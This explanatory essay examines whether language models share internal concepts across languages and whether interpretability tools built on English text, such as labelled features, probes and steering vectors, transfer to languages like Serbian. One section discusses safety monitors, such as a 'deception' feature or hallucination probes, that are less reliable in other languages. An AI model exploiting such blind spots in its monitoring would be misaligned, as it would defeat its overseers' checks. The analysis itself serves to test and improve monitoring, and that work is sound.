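A separate middle-layer feature for one concept is less likely to carry over to frontier models. But Lim and colleagues found that larger Gemma and Qwen models moved away from the English-like space in those layers, which would make them less abstract. They also tested whether this reduces the transfer of knowledge between languages. For each language, they correlated how strongly a model's layers favoured that language over English with how many correct answers transferred to it from other languages. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation was −0.5 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, −0.1 for the 7-billion one and 0 for the 32-billion one. On a commonsense test in ten languages, it stayed between −0.9 and −1.0 at all three sizes. So on the broader test, the largest model used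 knowledge from other languages equally well however far its latents were from English. Distance from English may be a poor guide to how much large models share between languages.

Anthropic has since looked inside newer models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), its researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it turns a middle-layer latent into a ranking of words, but it first corrects for what the later layers usually do:

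J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J · h) )

h(t) is the latent at position t in the chosen layer, h_final(t′) is the final latent at the same or a later position, W is the output matrix, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The average is over all such positions in 1,000 texts. Each vocabulary token thus gets a direction in each layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later.

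The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"), and it answered "大" ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". The researchers then swapped the latent's components along "big" and "bigger" for components along "long" and "longer", leaving the rest unchanged. The answer changed to "长" ("long").

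They suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers. The experiment shows that the direction for the English word matters to the Chinese answer. However, a shared concept of largeness that leans towards English would also lie close to "big", and changing it would have the same effect. The experiment also used only one prompt.

Another experiment in the same paper found that Sonnet 4.5 keeps track of language in more than one way. The researchers used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question:

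| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The exchange changed the answers to the first three kinds of question on nearly every passage, but had little effect on how the model continued the text or spotted the foreign sentence. The model must therefore write using other information about the language that the exchange didn't change. A more capable model hasn't replaced its language-specific machinery with one abstract marker.

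Translation seems to depend more on the word-like directions than answering multiple-choice questions does. When the researchers removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but it translated much worse than the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. However, these directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the latents, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the model is shared between languages.

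Small models can therefore be misleading about the amount of sharing across languages, and it is reasonable to be cautious about a language-specific concept found in only one small model. They still show that sharing exists, since even models with fewer than 200 million parameters have it. Like the small models, Sonnet 4.5 has a language-specific part as well as a shared one.

### Are larger models easier to interpret?

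Researchers usually label features by having a language model read the texts on which each feature is most active and write a short description, such as "Olympic athletes". If a large model has one feature for smallness in thirty languages, researchers need one label instead of thirty. This would make larger models easier to interpret, at least relative to the amount of knowledge they contain.

However, a model that shares every concept among three languages still needs a third as many features as one that shares none, so representing three times as many concepts would cancel the saving. Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's, but the researchers chose both sizes, so the difference doesn't measure how many concepts each model has.

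More abstract features may also be harder to label. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the next number should be about 45. Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

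Someone who saw only these texts might label the feature "tables and citations". The researchers recognised it because they had plotted its activity on 10,000 simple additions. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Working in so many contexts makes the original feature more useful to the model, but those contexts have nothing obvious in common.

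The same could happen with features shared between languages. A feature that is active on English, French and Chinese texts might represent a concept, punctuation or something that has no name in any of the three, and we can't tell which by counting the languages in which it is active.

The shared features that Lindsey and colleagues found on the prompt about "small" had recognisable meanings, which supports the claim, but the researchers reported this prompt because their method worked on it. The workspace paper compares models more systematically, using 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of this kind gave the expected answer in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

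The lens worked better on Anthropic's Sonnet than on the smaller Haiku, but no better on the larger Opus than on Sonnet. This is some evidence that more capable models aren't harder to interpret with this tool, but we learn little from it about languages. The lens also needs no labels, because each of its directions already belongs to a word. The argument about labels depends on whether a label that is right in English is also right in other languages, which researchers have tested.

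### Do tools built on English text work in other languages?

If a model uses the same features in every language, a tool that uses English text to find those features should also work on Hindi or Serbian text. This matters for safety because a developer might monitor a model with a feature labelled "deception" without knowing whether it responds to deception in Serbian.

Karne tested labels for Gemma 3 27B from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts them. He chose features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. He then counted how often each feature failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence:

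| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. With depth, the features became more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian.

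The gap between English and Serbian in this table is probably too large, because Karne selected the features by their response to English and Russian. The comparison of the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script played a part in the selection. The words are identical in both scripts, yet Cyrillic had 1.35 times as many misses as Latin at layer 53. Karne notes that this fits the likely amounts of training text, since Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and most Serbian online is in Latin script. A miss doesn't always mean that the model missed the content, because a more general feature may have responded instead.

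The versions with 1 and 12 billion parameters showed the same ordering of languages and the same growing gap between the scripts. So a 27-fold increase in size didn't remove the problem, though it may have changed its extent.

Better labels could show that a feature is unreliable in Serbian, but they wouldn't make it respond to Serbian text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, researchers labelled 540 features from texts in 15 languages for about $50, of which $45 went on checking the labels. At that price, labelling and checking all 30 million features in Haiku's dictionary would cost about $2.8 million.

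Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's latents, transfer fairly well across languages for grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, then tested them in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. The probes generally did better than checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. The researchers think this may be because the models were trained on much more English, so English may be the best language for building a tool.

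*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports a similar result for German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. The researchers first checked that the models' latents contain enough information about grammaticality in these languages for a probe to detect. Without this check, one can't tell whether a probe fails because it was trained on English or because the model doesn't know the language.

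Detecting false statements is harder. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that probes for hallucinations, meaning answers that a model has made up, transferred better between subject areas than between languages. In one test, researchers trained the probes on Arabic data, applied them to other data and measured the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Across six models, probes of the latents had an AUC between 49.6% for Allam, a model built for Arabic, and 78.0% for Aya.

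The probe for Allam still had an F1 score of 88.9%, which looks good. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right (precision, P) with the share of hallucinations found (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 80% of the answers were hallucinations, a probe that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 score of 88.9%. Anyone who applies a monitor to a new language should therefore also check a measure on which flagging every answer scores poorly.

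Steering vectors also transfer in part between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), researchers computed directions for types of figurative language in one language and applied them while a model wrote in another. On average, the models produced the intended type 20.4% of the time, up from 12.1%, with gains in 23 of 24 combinations of model and language. Bengali gained between 4.4 and 8.7 percentage points from vectors made in other languages. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a vector works better in languages whose representations resemble those of the language it came from.

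*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* reports an advantage for English vectors, which is useful to anyone with tools in English, but it does not test whether that advantage changes with model size.

Lim and colleagues did compare sizes, in a different kind of test. They computed the average difference between the latents of English questions and those of the same questions in another language:

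v = average of [ h(English question) − h(translated question) ]

They then added γv to the latent when the model was about to answer a question in that language, to push it towards English. This raised accuracy in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, most with γ between 2 and 3. The gains were smaller in larger models. In the largest Qwen model, the push sometimes made answers more consistent with English but less accurate.

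They suggest that the larger models have less room for improvement, or that a linear push no longer fits how they represent language. The larger models may also already use shared concepts well and not need the push, so the result doesn't show whether sharing grows with size. It does show that a method that works on a small model can stop working on a large one. Neither Lim's team nor Karne found that English-based tools transferred better as models grew. A monitor built in English needs testing in every language it covers, whatever the size of the model.

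### Does the share keep rising up to the frontier?

Frontier models may share even more circuitry across languages than Claude 3.5 Haiku, since Anthropic states that shared circuitry "increases with model scale". This inference assumes that Haiku shares more than the smaller model because it is larger, and that the trend continues in still larger models. Both assumptions are uncertain, because the comparison includes only two models and the overlap measure also depends on the dictionaries and the length of the texts.

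Haiku is the most capable model for which researchers have published the overlap of features between languages, but its size is unknown. Among models of known size, the largest is Gemma 3 27B, which Karne measured. Chen and colleagues counted shared neurons only in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Researchers have tested the largest Llama-2, which has 70 billion parameters, for shared concepts and for similarity between languages, but not for the overlap of its features.

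All these models are far from the frontier of late 2026. Haiku is two years old, and several generations have followed it. Even Opus 4.6, the newest model in the workspace paper, is no longer Anthropic's strongest. Leading models can now work on programming and research tasks for hours at a time, which Haiku could not.

Developers also now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for solving a problem, often after writing out a long chain of reasoning. Nobody knows how this affects sharing between languages. If most of the reasoning is in English, it might strengthen the lean towards English without changing how much the languages share. If the training includes problems in many languages, it might increase sharing in models of any size.

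There is evidence that training after pretraining changes what a model represents. Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to compare a pretrained model with its finished version. While still reading a user's message, only the finished version showed reactions such as empathy or concern about safety. Extrapolating from size leaves out such changes. Fine-tuning seemed to raise the proportion of neurons shared by all languages in BLOOMZ compared with BLOOM, which is a reason to expect that later training can also change how much a model shares across languages.

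Any trend must also flatten at some point, because an IoU can't exceed 1. The overlap in Anthropic's graph is at most around 0.3, so it could double only once. The limit may be much lower in practice, since every model needs some features for reading and writing each language. Two models are too few to show where the trend would flatten.

Behavioural tests suggest that some of the benefit of size levels off early. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tests whether a model can use knowledge from one language in another, with questions on films, music and sport. Larger models did better in every family, but the gains shrank as the models grew. On music, even the small models did well, which left little room for improvement. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier result that transfer between languages in Qwen 2.5 improved with size only up to 14 billion parameters. These tests don't measure sharing inside the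 model, and transfer could level off because the remaining questions are hard for other reasons. But if shared features make transfer possible, these results are the best available hint that the trend slows well below the frontier.

Frontier models still plausibly share more features across languages than Haiku does, because they understand most languages better and shared features depend partly on understanding. But this is a guess based on capability, and it doesn't support predicting a particular number or a steady rise.

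### What outsiders and developers could measure

Anyone with enough computing power can study open-weight models. Google's Gemma 3 is the most convenient family because public sparse autoencoders cover every layer of several sizes. With Karne's sentences and code, outsiders could calculate his ratio of translation overlap to paraphrase overlap at each size, and check whether the gap in label failures between English and Serbian narrows as models get larger.

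Researchers can also use the Jacobian lens on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one, and Neuronpedia hosts readouts for others. The test with "big" and "long" would be more informative at several model sizes and with more languages. For the Chinese question, one could swap the English directions in one run, the German ones for "groß" and "lang" in another, and the Chinese ones in a third. If the English swap is the most effective in a small model and all three are about equally effective in a large one, the lean towards English shrinks with size. The test would only work for single-token words, since the basic lens has no direction for longer ones.

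Training a dictionary for one of the largest open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, would be expensive. Outsiders could instead use measures that need no dictionary, such as the similarity of neuron activity on translated texts, or move latents from one prompt to another as Dumas and colleagues did with "book" and "lemon". Even then, they would usually have to compare models that differ in training as well as size.

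With closed models, outsiders can only test behaviour. One of Lim and colleagues' measures needs nothing but the answers:

transfer from A to B = questions answered correctly in both A and B ÷ questions answered correctly in A

If a model gets 80 questions right in English and 60 of the same questions right in Hindi, the transfer from English to Hindi is 0.75. This score can be high even if the model learnt the facts separately in each language, so it can't replace examining the model's internal representations.

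Only a developer can measure feature overlap in a closed model. Anthropic could repeat the comparison of translated paragraphs with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, using the same texts and dictionaries of matched quality. It could include checkpoints from earlier in training and the pretrained version of each model. The pretrained versions would separate the effect of later training from that of size. Anthropic also knows how many parameters each model has and how much Chinese or French text each was trained on. If it wanted to keep these figures private, it could publish ratios, such as one model having four times as many parameters as another and twice as much Chinese training text.
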